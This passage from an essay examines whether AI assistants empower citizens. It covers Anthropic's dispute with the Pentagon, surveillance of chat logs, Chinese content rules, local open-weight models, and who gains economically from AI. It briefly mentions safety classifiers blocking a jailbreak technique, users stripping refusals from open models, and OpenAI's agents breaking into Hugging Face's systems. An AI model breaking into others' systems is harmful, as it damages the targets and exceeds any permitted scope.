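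On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. News reports up to 3 December mentioned no decision.

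The surviving designation excludes Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Contractors can still use Claude for everything else, as MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* explained when the D.C. Circuit first declined to suspend the designation in April. Neither designation changed the version of Claude that civilians use. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came closer to forcing Anthropic to change its product, but it concerned the version supplied to the government.

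The case is therefore weak evidence that a government can turn citizens' assistants against them. It is better evidence of how little control a provider has over the government's own AI. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, and cannot alter the model or shut it down once the military has installed it. Supporters of wide access want everyone to have this independence, but civilians who use Claude through Anthropic's servers do not have it.

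Anthropic's refusal also resembles a soldier's refusal to fire, since the government wanted the company's help with surveillance and force. As with the guardsman at Berkeley, the effect of refusing depended on whether others joined in, and one company's refusal did little to stop the government from getting AI elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

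The Pentagon's side also has a democratic argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military can't plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company that can veto surveillance could later veto something voters want. This argument is strongest where legislators and courts keep what counts as lawful up to date, and much weaker if the government is trying to escape their restraints.

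### Reading what users have typed

A government can learn a lot from people's conversations with an AI assistant, because they tell it what they are planning, who is helping them and what they are afraid of, much of which they used to keep to themselves.

In the United States, the main law on stored messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Investigators can use a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval, to find out who owns an account and how they pay for it. To read the contents, they generally need a warrant, which requires convincing a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. While they prepare the application, they can require the provider to preserve the records for 90 days, renewable once. A judge may also issue a gag order forbidding the provider from telling the user. The law predates chatbots, so exactly how it applies to them is not fully settled,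 but OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant before disclosing conversations.

A warrant can require an AI company to identify a user from the prompts they typed. In a 2025 investigation in Maine, a man suspected of running child abuse websites told an undercover agent about some of his prompts to ChatGPT, and agents then got a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the account that had sent them. Few people would object in such a case, but police who had a distinctive passage from a protest leaflet could in principle ask a provider whose account had produced it. Whether they succeeded would depend on what a judge considered a crime, and a protest can involve one, since blocking a road is an offence in many countries.

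A court can make a company keep conversations that users have deleted. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have erased, including deleted ones, because the *New York Times* wanted evidence for a copyright suit. The duty to keep new logs lasted until September. It applied to ordinary ChatGPT users but not to those on the company's Enterprise plan, so people with less expensive accounts had less privacy. The users had done nothing to prompt the order, which came from a private lawsuit rather than a police investigation.

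Safety measures also create records that governments could demand, and a provider that monitors more closely for misuse has more to hand over. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and says it will use the data only for safety. That promise would not by itself exempt the data from a valid warrant.

Investigators can sometimes get records of AI use without going through the provider. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could use documents that Bradley Heppner, a financier charged with fraud, had produced with Claude while preparing his defence. Agents had seized the documents in a search. Legal privilege did not protect them, though it might have protected a conversation with his lawyer. Some people have proposed a similar privilege for conversations with AI.

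Providers publish the number of government requests they receive. These figures show roughly how common the practice is, but an organiser cannot learn from them whether the police have read her conversations, and a gag order may stop her provider from telling her.

Reading conversations seems the most useful of these powers against an organised opposition. If a government withdraws a model, people notice and look for another, but an organiser who doesn't know the police are reading their conversations will keep supplying names and dates. If the ruler in the invented general strike could read the plans, the strikers might be worse off using AI assistants than meeting in a kitchen. In the United States, the need for a warrant makes this surveillance slow and targeted, at least while judges review applications seriously. Citizens elsewhere may have no such protection.

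### Shaping the answers

China regulates what AI assistants tell the public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or split the country. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must act against the user, for example by warning or suspending them, and must keep the records and report the matter to the authorities.

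A Chinese technical standard from 2024 set out how companies could test their compliance. A company should have at least 500 questions that its model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95 per cent of them. It should also have at least 500 that the model ought to answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history, and the model should refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. The model therefore had to discuss the political system while staying within the rules on content, and a company could not comply by making it avoid politics altogether.

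Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models the same political questions for *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers, which is consistent with these rules. The rules for AI may not be the only cause, because Chinese models also learn from text that censors have filtered. But the answers themselves are certainly filtered too. When DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, users saw it start answering questions on sensitive subjects and then delete what it had written.

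Users can tell that something is missing when an assistant refuses to answer or deletes its answer, but a short, fluent answer that leaves out a massacre or a successful strike gives them no such sign. In *Project Deal*, people whose assistants got them worse prices rated the results as fair, even though they had money at stake and could see the prices. Someone asking how other tenants forced a landlord to make repairs would find it even harder to notice what her assistant had left out.

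Such an assistant still obeys its provider and the state, but it follows its owner's instructions only when they do not conflict with theirs. The diffusion claim assumes that each citizen's assistant acts in her interest. Where the state can decide what every assistant says, giving everyone one could strengthen the state by placing a patient and persuasive representative of it in each household.

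The Fable 5 suspension led to a much milder kind of shaping. While negotiating with the government, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When it flags a request, the user is told and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. The classifier has nothing to do with politics, and a provider would want to block dangerous requests anyway. Still, government pressure changed the assistants that civilians use, which the much more public Pentagon dispute did not.

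Chinese methods would face serious legal obstacles in the United States. Judge Lin relied on a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that the First Amendment bars officials from suppressing speech by attacking the speaker's business relationships. However, the D.C. Circuit's decision suggests a way around that limit, because a government that is a large enough customer can describe its demands as contract terms.

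### How far providers protect their users

Anthropic's record is evidence that governments do not simply control providers. The company refused a demand from the world's most powerful military, sued, and within a month of the original announcement won a preliminary injunction that stopped the government from enforcing the wider ban. It kept serving the public throughout. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, civil liberties groups of the left and right, and employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google. On 19 November 2026, with the Pentagon's exclusion still in force, Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, according to a Romanian press report, Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

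Governments also need the providers. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and by April, with the lawsuits under way, the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. This need gives a company leverage, and citizens may benefit when the company uses it to refuse mass surveillance.

But a provider uses its leverage for its own purposes, which may differ from its users'. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon when refusing meant losing contracts, but when Commerce issued a binding order that took away its best product, the company complied the same evening. It won the product back partly by promising closer cooperation, in negotiations that did not include its hundreds of millions of users. Bove suggests that the coming stock market listing gave Anthropic a further reason to make peace with the government, since investors would worry about a government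 that could switch off its models.

The government could also pressure Anthropic through its customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted the company in alarm after the February announcements, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic could afford to fight because it was one of the world's most valuable private companies. A small provider that served mainly activists or journalists might have closed before a judge heard its case.

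Court cases take time, even when a provider wins. Judge Lin issued her first order 27 days after the announcements, which is fast for a court, and her final ruling five months later. A company can survive such a wait, but a protest may be over by then. In Georgia, where the courts upheld the protest fines, a provider might not win at all.

The premise that governments control the systems citizens' assistants run on therefore overstates their control in the United States in 2026, where companies can refuse government demands and courts sometimes back them. The premise is much closer to the truth in China, where the rules apply to every public AI service. In countries between these two, government control depends on whether the provider has something to lose there and whether judges are independent. A citizen who trusts neither the provider nor the courts can look for a provider in another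 country, or run an open-weight model on her own computer if she can find one that is good enough.

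## Running an assistant on hardware one owns

A government that wants to withdraw Claude or ChatGPT can order one company to do so, but with an open-weight model there may be nobody who could carry out the order. Once a developer has published the parameters, anyone can copy the file, and the developer can neither take it back nor see how people use it. AISI regards this as a lasting risk because users can remove the safeguards, but also as a benefit because no provider can alter or retire a model people already have. The order that took Fable 5 away from the public would not have affected a copy on a citizen's own computer, and investigators could not have demanded her conversations from a provider. They could still have searched her home and read whatever she had saved, as agents did with Bradley Heppner's documents.

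Running an assistant on hardware one owns is the main reply to the premise that assistants run on systems other people control. The strength of that reply depends largely on what the hardware costs and how good a model it can run.

### Memory and price

A computer has to hold a model's parameters in fast memory to answer at a useful speed. The memory needed is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. Developers often store a parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. Users can round it to 4 bits, or half a byte, which makes the model a quarter of the size but somewhat less accurate.

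| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 1.05 trillion (the size of Mistral Large 4) | 2,100 GB | 1,050 GB | 525 GB |

The conversation itself takes extra memory, and a long document can add several gigabytes.

Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory, so the smaller model fits comfortably at 4 bits. Nvidia announced the card at $1,999, but by November 2026 the cheapest one at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. In Germany, the lowest price on 30 November was €7,176, down from a peak of about €8,000, according to Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026). The buyer also needs a computer for the card. The 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti cost $761 earlier in the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090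 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. The 32-billion-parameter model would fill that card and leave no memory for a conversation, but a 14-billion-parameter model needs 7 GB.

The larger model is too big even for Apple's Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. That machine costs at least $22,299, and Apple sold the same amount of memory for $9,499 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). Several Mac Studios can pool their memory, however, according to Digital Trends' *Apple’s M5 Ultra Mac Studio gets a huge AI boost* (2026). Two 256 GB machines cost less than one with 512 GB, as Pandey (2026) notes in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*. Three 256 GB machines would therefore hold the model for less than $33,500.

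Few households could pay that, but a tenants' union with a thousand members could buy the three machines for less than $34 per member. The members would have to take turns, because such a small system can serve only a few people at once. Whoever looked after it would become a small provider, whom the police could visit in person.

For almost everyone, renting access to an open-weight model is far cheaper than buying the hardware to run it. Any company with enough computers can host such a model, so a user who loses one host can move to another. In AISI's tests, a run of 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The main advantage of owning the hardware is privacy, since a host can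 read what its customers type and can be legally required to hand over what it keeps.

### How far behind open models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The average gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

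In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber measure.

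The true lag may be longer than Epoch's estimate of four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also applied to Epoch's estimate, the lag would be seven or eight months. Part of the difference may come from how the private tests are run, because testers often use outside hosts, which may run open models badly.

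A lag in months is also a poor measure of how far ahead the best closed model is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used intelligence index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (The Decoder) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, later beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but trailed the American leaders by a wide margin. If closed models started to improve twice as fast, the same four-month lag would mean twice the difference in ability.

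These estimates are for the best open-weight models, which are much too large for a gaming card. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on one were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models. That July, the Chinese company Alibaba released a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters that scored 53 on the same kind of intelligence index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December, and GPT-5 scored 69 a week after the Qwen model came out. Epoch warned that the lag in everyday use might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

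Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. That was slightly below OpenAI's o3, which was ten months older and scored 147.3, and almost 12 points below Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out the same month as Qwen. The margins of error for Qwen and o3 overlap, and rounding Qwen's weights to 4 bits might lower its score. A household with a good gaming card is therefore probably about a year behind what companies sell to the public. The card cost less than $2,500 at the time of Epoch's first estimate and has since become much more expensive.

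### When the lag matters

For a task with a fixed standard, a model that is a year behind the best may do almost as well. The tribunal that cut David's rent in London needed evidence of what similar flats cost, and a model that can compare listings and write clearly could help him provide it. A better model might write a more elegant letter without lowering the rent further. An older model might lack information about a new law such as the Renters' Rights Act, but he could give it the text.

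Many paying customers may not need the newest models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Those models are too large for most homes, but small models may later reach a similar level if the pattern of the past few years continues.

The lag matters more when the result depends on which side has the better AI. A tenant whose agent is a year older than her landlord's may get a worse deal without noticing, as the people with weaker agents did in *Project Deal*. A weaker model can still be useful to someone with other advantages. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.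 On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face also had its own engineers and full access to the computers under attack, which few citizens in a dispute with a ministry would have.

### What the owner still depends on

Hardware prices rose largely because big companies were buying the same parts. Tom's Hardware reports that suppliers were diverting memory and other components to companies building AI systems, and that memory prices had risen 500 per cent in twelve months. Graphics cards became 35 per cent more expensive in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). Sometimes buyers could not get the parts at all. TechRadar reports that Apple stopped selling the 512 GB option in March 2026 and the 256 GB option by May, and did not bring back 512 GB until late October. Citizens who want AI as a counterweight to large companies therefore must bid against such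 companies for chips. This supports the premise that power rests on money and infrastructure, although a citizen who already owns a good computer can keep using it whatever happens to prices.

The owner also needs electricity, and a gaming computer will not run for long on a battery. If she wants an assistant on her phone, she usually has to install it through Apple's or Google's app store. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after the US attorney general demanded its removal.

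A local model can draft an order or a payment without anyone's permission, but carrying it out requires a website that accepts AI agents and a bank that will move the money. Amazon's case against Perplexity suggests that a website may be able to refuse an agent even when its owner has authorised it, and running the agent at home instead of in a data centre would make no difference. The frozen bank accounts in Georgia would also have stopped a local assistant from paying for anything.

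Finally, the owner needs some developer to release the weights of the next model. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a hosted service. A company that gives models away to attract users may stop once it has enough users.

Most of the strongest open-weight models named here come from Chinese companies, and a copy run at home keeps its training, so it may still leave out politically sensitive facts. An owner can often remove a model's trained refusals, according to AISI, but she first has to notice that something is wrong. Comparing answers from models made in different countries would help, and being able to download several makes that easier.

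### An assistant during a blackout

Iran's internet blackout during the crackdown of January 2026 shows where a local model would help. A model already on a laptop in Tehran would have kept working as long as the laptop had power. The laptop's owner could have asked how to dress a wound, translated a witness's account into English or sorted a handwritten list of missing people. A 16 GB model file fits on an ordinary memory stick, so neighbours with computers powerful enough to run it could have copied it that way.

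She could not have learned from the model what was happening two streets away, because its information would have ended with its training. Nor could she have used it to warn a relative or send the witness's account abroad. The group that verified detainees' names needed reports from relatives and local contacts, and a laptop with no connection could only have organised the reports people brought to it. Arendt thought that terror works by isolating people. A local assistant can help an isolated person think, but she still needs a radio, a courier or a meeting place to act with others.

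The laptop would also have protected her only from remote surveillance. Agents could still have demanded its password, as they did for the Nakhii sisters' phones.

### Restricting the weights

The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open-weight models. The export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 would be hard to apply to weights that are already public. Anthropic could cut off its users because they reached the model through its servers, but a developer cannot cut off people who have downloaded the weights to their own computers.

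A government that wanted to restrict open weights would therefore have to act mainly before publication. It could forbid a developer to release a model, or require the model to pass a safety test first. An American ban would not directly bind Z.ai or Moonshot, but it might stop American companies from hosting their models. China's government is better placed to stop the releases, since it has authority over both companies.

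Developers may also withhold models without an order if they decide that openness is too dangerous. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, defends openness by arguing that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls that overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than a hospital can. Developers persuaded by Papadatos could still publish models that write appeals and read leases well, so a tenant would lose little at first. If they stopped publishing altogether, she could keep the model she had downloaded, but in 2030 she would still be using one from 2026.

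## Who has gained from generative AI so far

Citizens who want AI on their own hardware have to compete with large companies for chips, so it matters who has made money from AI so far. By late 2025, 56 per cent of American adults used generative AI, and most users paid nothing for it. Large companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the computers that run it. Users could be much better off and still end up with a smaller share of what AI produces.

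### How to divide the gain

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and what she pays. Suppose a student would pay up to $30 a month for an AI assistant that costs $20. Her surplus is $10. If the provider spends $15 a month to serve her, it makes a profit of $5, so she gets two thirds of the $15 total gain.

The gain is harder to trace when people use AI at work. When AI helps a clerk do her job faster, the gain appears in her wages if her employer gives her a rise, or in his profits if he gives her more work for the same pay. Competition may then force him to cut his prices, which passes the gain to his customers.

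Asset values need separate treatment because a share price reflects the profits investors expect. Adding a rise in the price to the profits that follow would count the same money twice, and those profits may never come. But shareholders can sell their shares or borrow against them today, which users cannot do with their consumer surplus.

A group's share of the gain can also fall while the amount it receives rises. Suppose AI at first adds 10 to a country's wealth, of which users get 8 and owners 2. Later it adds 100, and each group gets 50. Users now gain more than six times as much, but their share has dropped from 80 to 50 per cent. The amount matters to someone who owes rent, because her debt doesn't grow when other people get richer. But when people bid against each other for a graphics card, an advertisement before an election or the best lawyer in town, the share matters because each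 bidder is competing with other people's money.

### What users would want for giving it up

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated consumer surplus in the United States from two surveys of AI users, in July 2025 and March 2026. They asked each person whether she would give up all AI tools for a month in return for one randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The proportion who refused each sum let them estimate w, the average amount that users would want. With N users, the surplus for a year is

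w × N × 12.

Surveys put the value of generative AI to its users at $116 billion a year in July 2025 and $172 billion a year in March 2026. The March total is based on about 115 million users and an average value of $124.50 per user per month. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports a third survey, which put the total at $183 billion a year in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the average value per user had fallen slightly.

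The average is much higher than the amount most people would want. Half of the users in March 2026 would have given up AI for a month for about $11. If everyone had valued it at that amount, the total would have been about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. Twelve per cent of people refused even $500, and the method counts each of them as wanting exactly $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this as cautious, since some of them might have held out for more. But the offer was hypothetical, and some may have refused without thinking hard about the money.

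Participants in earlier experiments with this method, which Brynjolfsson (2025) describes, had a reason to answer carefully because they could lose what they agreed to give up. Respondents to the AI surveys faced no such risk and probably exaggerated by about as much each time, so the growth in value between the surveys is more reliable than the totals.

Adding up individual answers also misses the effect of competition between users. Almost half of the people in the 2026 survey used AI for work. A freelance web designer might refuse $500 to give up AI because she needs it to keep up with her rivals. If they all lost it together, she might earn as much as before. Her answer is a good measure of what she would lose if she alone lost access, but not of what she and her rivals have gained together.

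An earlier estimate put consumer surplus at $97 billion in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. The figures come from an article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). In a set of slides, Collis concludes that consumers received about 93 per cent of the gains ($97 billion of $104 billion). The slides also show that about 44 per cent of users would have given up AI for a month for $1.

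The 93 per cent figure does not show how the gain was divided, because it counts providers' revenue before they pay for computers, electricity and staff. If a provider spends more on serving its users than they pay, its investors are funding part of the users' benefit, which may not last once the investors want a return. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the 2026 figure with $14.2 billion of worldwide revenue, but that number is a forecast for 2025 and leaves out what companies pay for AI. Users probably gained far more than providers earned from them, though the ratio is very uncertain.

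Much of what users gain would never appear in their pay. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says 70% of ChatGPT Use is Non-Work Related*. The study covered 1.5 million conversations, all on consumer plans, so it left out the accounts that companies buy for their staff. OpenAI's own economists did much of the work, and the company has an interest in the result, which its article *How people are using ChatGPT* presents as support for treating access to AI as a basic right.

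People with lower incomes share in these benefits. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that about 10 per cent of the world's adults had taken up ChatGPT by July 2025, with faster growth in poorer countries. In the American surveys, people with higher incomes valued AI only slightly more than others did, and a college degree made no clear difference. However, educated people in well-paid jobs were more likely to use AI at work, where users have the best chance of earning income from it.

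### Pay in Denmark

In several early trials, programmers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI, although one study of experienced open-source developers found that AI made them 19 per cent slower. The speed gains made it reasonable to expect that AI would raise wages, but workers who finish sooner may not earn more. The trials also tested tools that developers have since replaced.

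In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) examined whether using AI chatbots affected workers' earnings. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed especially likely to affect, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. They then compared the earnings of people who had taken up chatbots with those of similar people who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

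Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent. Even people who used chatbots every day and reported large benefits had no measurable gain in pay. An earlier version of the paper (2025) put the average time saved at 3 per cent, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week, so there was little gain for workers and employers to share. Because 85 per cent of users spent the saved time on other tasks at work, employers may have got more work for the same wages.

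Some chatbot users moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. One possible explanation is that AI gives people expertise that would otherwise take years to acquire. Another is that ambitious people are more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs. There were too few of these workers to change the average.

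The Danish records end in December 2024, before companies used AI agents on the scale they do now. They are good evidence that two years of chatbot use did not raise pay, but they do not cover later systems.

### Young workers in America

More recently, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month in the United States, up to June 2026. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment at the firms in their sample grew about 6 per cent overall and about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses.

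Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10 per cent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as it did elsewhere. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Employers created this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, rather than by dismissing those they had. Base pay did not adjust noticeably. However, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the researchers' summary, notes that base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, so the payroll data could miss gains at the top of the pay scale.

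AI may not be the main reason for the gap. Employ America's *Don’t Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* points out that recent graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years before AI spread, and that only 3.7 per cent of American firms reported using AI in September 2023. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he thinks remote work is a more likely cause.

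The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that remote work can explain 64 per cent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for Youth Unemployment*. Remote work could have this effect because managers find it harder to train beginners they rarely meet, a difficulty supported by research cited in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026).

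Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained after they accounted for remote work. It was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to replace human tasks, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where they mostly use it to assist workers. Remote work would not obviously explain that pattern. But the gap shrank when the researchers controlled for education, and it was larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Their sample contains few firms with fewer than ten employees. They describe the gap as an early warning and do not claim that AI caused it.

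The Danish study gives another reason to doubt that AI is replacing beginners. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. If it were replacing them, one would expect the largest falls where people used it most. Firms without AI may have stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people later, or something else may have reduced hiring everywhere. In Britain, researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI, according to a brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute.

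Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a monthly government survey of households to check whether graduates' unemployment had also risen, as it should have if AI were shutting them out of work. According to the Greek news site reporter.gr, unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3 per cent from June to August 2026, higher than a year earlier but within the normal range. It did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees.

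Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom official unemployment figures leave out. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this wider measure showed no significant increase either. Fairlie and Wu also found some link across occupations between unemployment and the availability of remote work.

Their result is compatible with the gap in the payroll data. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a shop manager is not unemployed, and young people's employment did grow in less exposed occupations. That graduate may earn less than she had hoped, but neither result would show this. A household survey also has a smaller sample than millions of payroll records and could miss a modest change. Together, the studies suggest that AI may have made some careers harder to start but has not yet greatly reduced employers'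 need for workers in general.

### What companies have gained

Most companies do not appear to have gained much from AI either. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June, found that 80 per cent of those who used AI at work said it made them more productive. Only 37 per cent said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as in 2025.

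Only about 6 per cent attributed at least 5 per cent of those earnings to AI and called its effect significant. That share was also flat. These answers are opinions, and more than 40 per cent of the AI users who described its effect on their own work were top executives, who may have wanted to defend their spending. Executives and senior managers were also less likely to report problems such as stress or pressure to take on more work: 31 per cent did, compared with 47 per cent of the people below them.

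Large organisations moved ahead in using AI agents. Among those with revenue of at least $1 billion, the share using agents beyond the trial stage rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while among smaller organisations it stayed at 22 per cent. This fits the European figures showing that large firms are much more likely to use AI at all. If agents eventually make firms much more profitable, the large ones will have a head start. The survey does not show that agents have done this yet, and large firms may simply be spending more on experiments that bring in nothing.

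Some of the gains may be transfers from one company to another. Almost a third of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one piece of software because AI tools let its own staff build it. The money the customer saves this way is revenue the software seller loses. About a fifth said the running costs of AI had limited their use of it, so part of what companies save goes to AI providers.

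*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), an unusually detailed study of one software company, shows why more output need not mean more profit. It followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set the goal of doubling each engineer's completed code changes within twelve months. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so its results are closer to the best that firms could expect than to an average.

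The announcement itself changed little. Developers completed about 12 per cent more changes when they started using AI, and the number kept rising as they gained experience. Output per developer did not come close to doubling until the tenth month. The extra changes were larger than before and included more new features and repairs, so developers had not reached the target just by splitting their work into smaller changes. Working on more days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

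The extra code created more work for the people who check it. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, machines soon reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not have to undo changes more often. But He and colleagues did not measure the company's sales or its developers' pay. If customers got more features at the old price, they may have received most of the benefit. If nobody wanted the features, hardly anyone benefited except the AI provider.

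### Who owns the computers

Spending on infrastructure is far more concentrated than the use of AI. The five largest cloud companies were on track to spend more than $650 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026). Meta alone planned to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion. Demand for rented computing was also growing fast, with Google's cloud business up 63 per cent and Amazon's up 28 per cent.

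This money goes to the firms that sell chips, memory, buildings and power. A chip-maker gets paid whether or not its customers recover what they spent, so suppliers such as Nvidia are in a safer position than the builders of data centres.

The cloud companies profit only if enough customers keep paying to use the equipment. As The Next Web points out, spending on this scale makes sense only if AI makes those customers more productive. The McKinsey survey shows little sign of such gains in company earnings so far. If the gains never come, shareholders will have paid for cheap AI that the public enjoyed, but if they do, the companies will own machines that most of the economy needs.

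The $650 billion is worldwide spending, some of it unrelated to AI, while the $172 billion in consumer surplus is a benefit to American users, so the two figures are not parts of the same gain. Users stop benefiting when they lose access, whereas a data centre can bring in money for years, and its owner decides who may use it.

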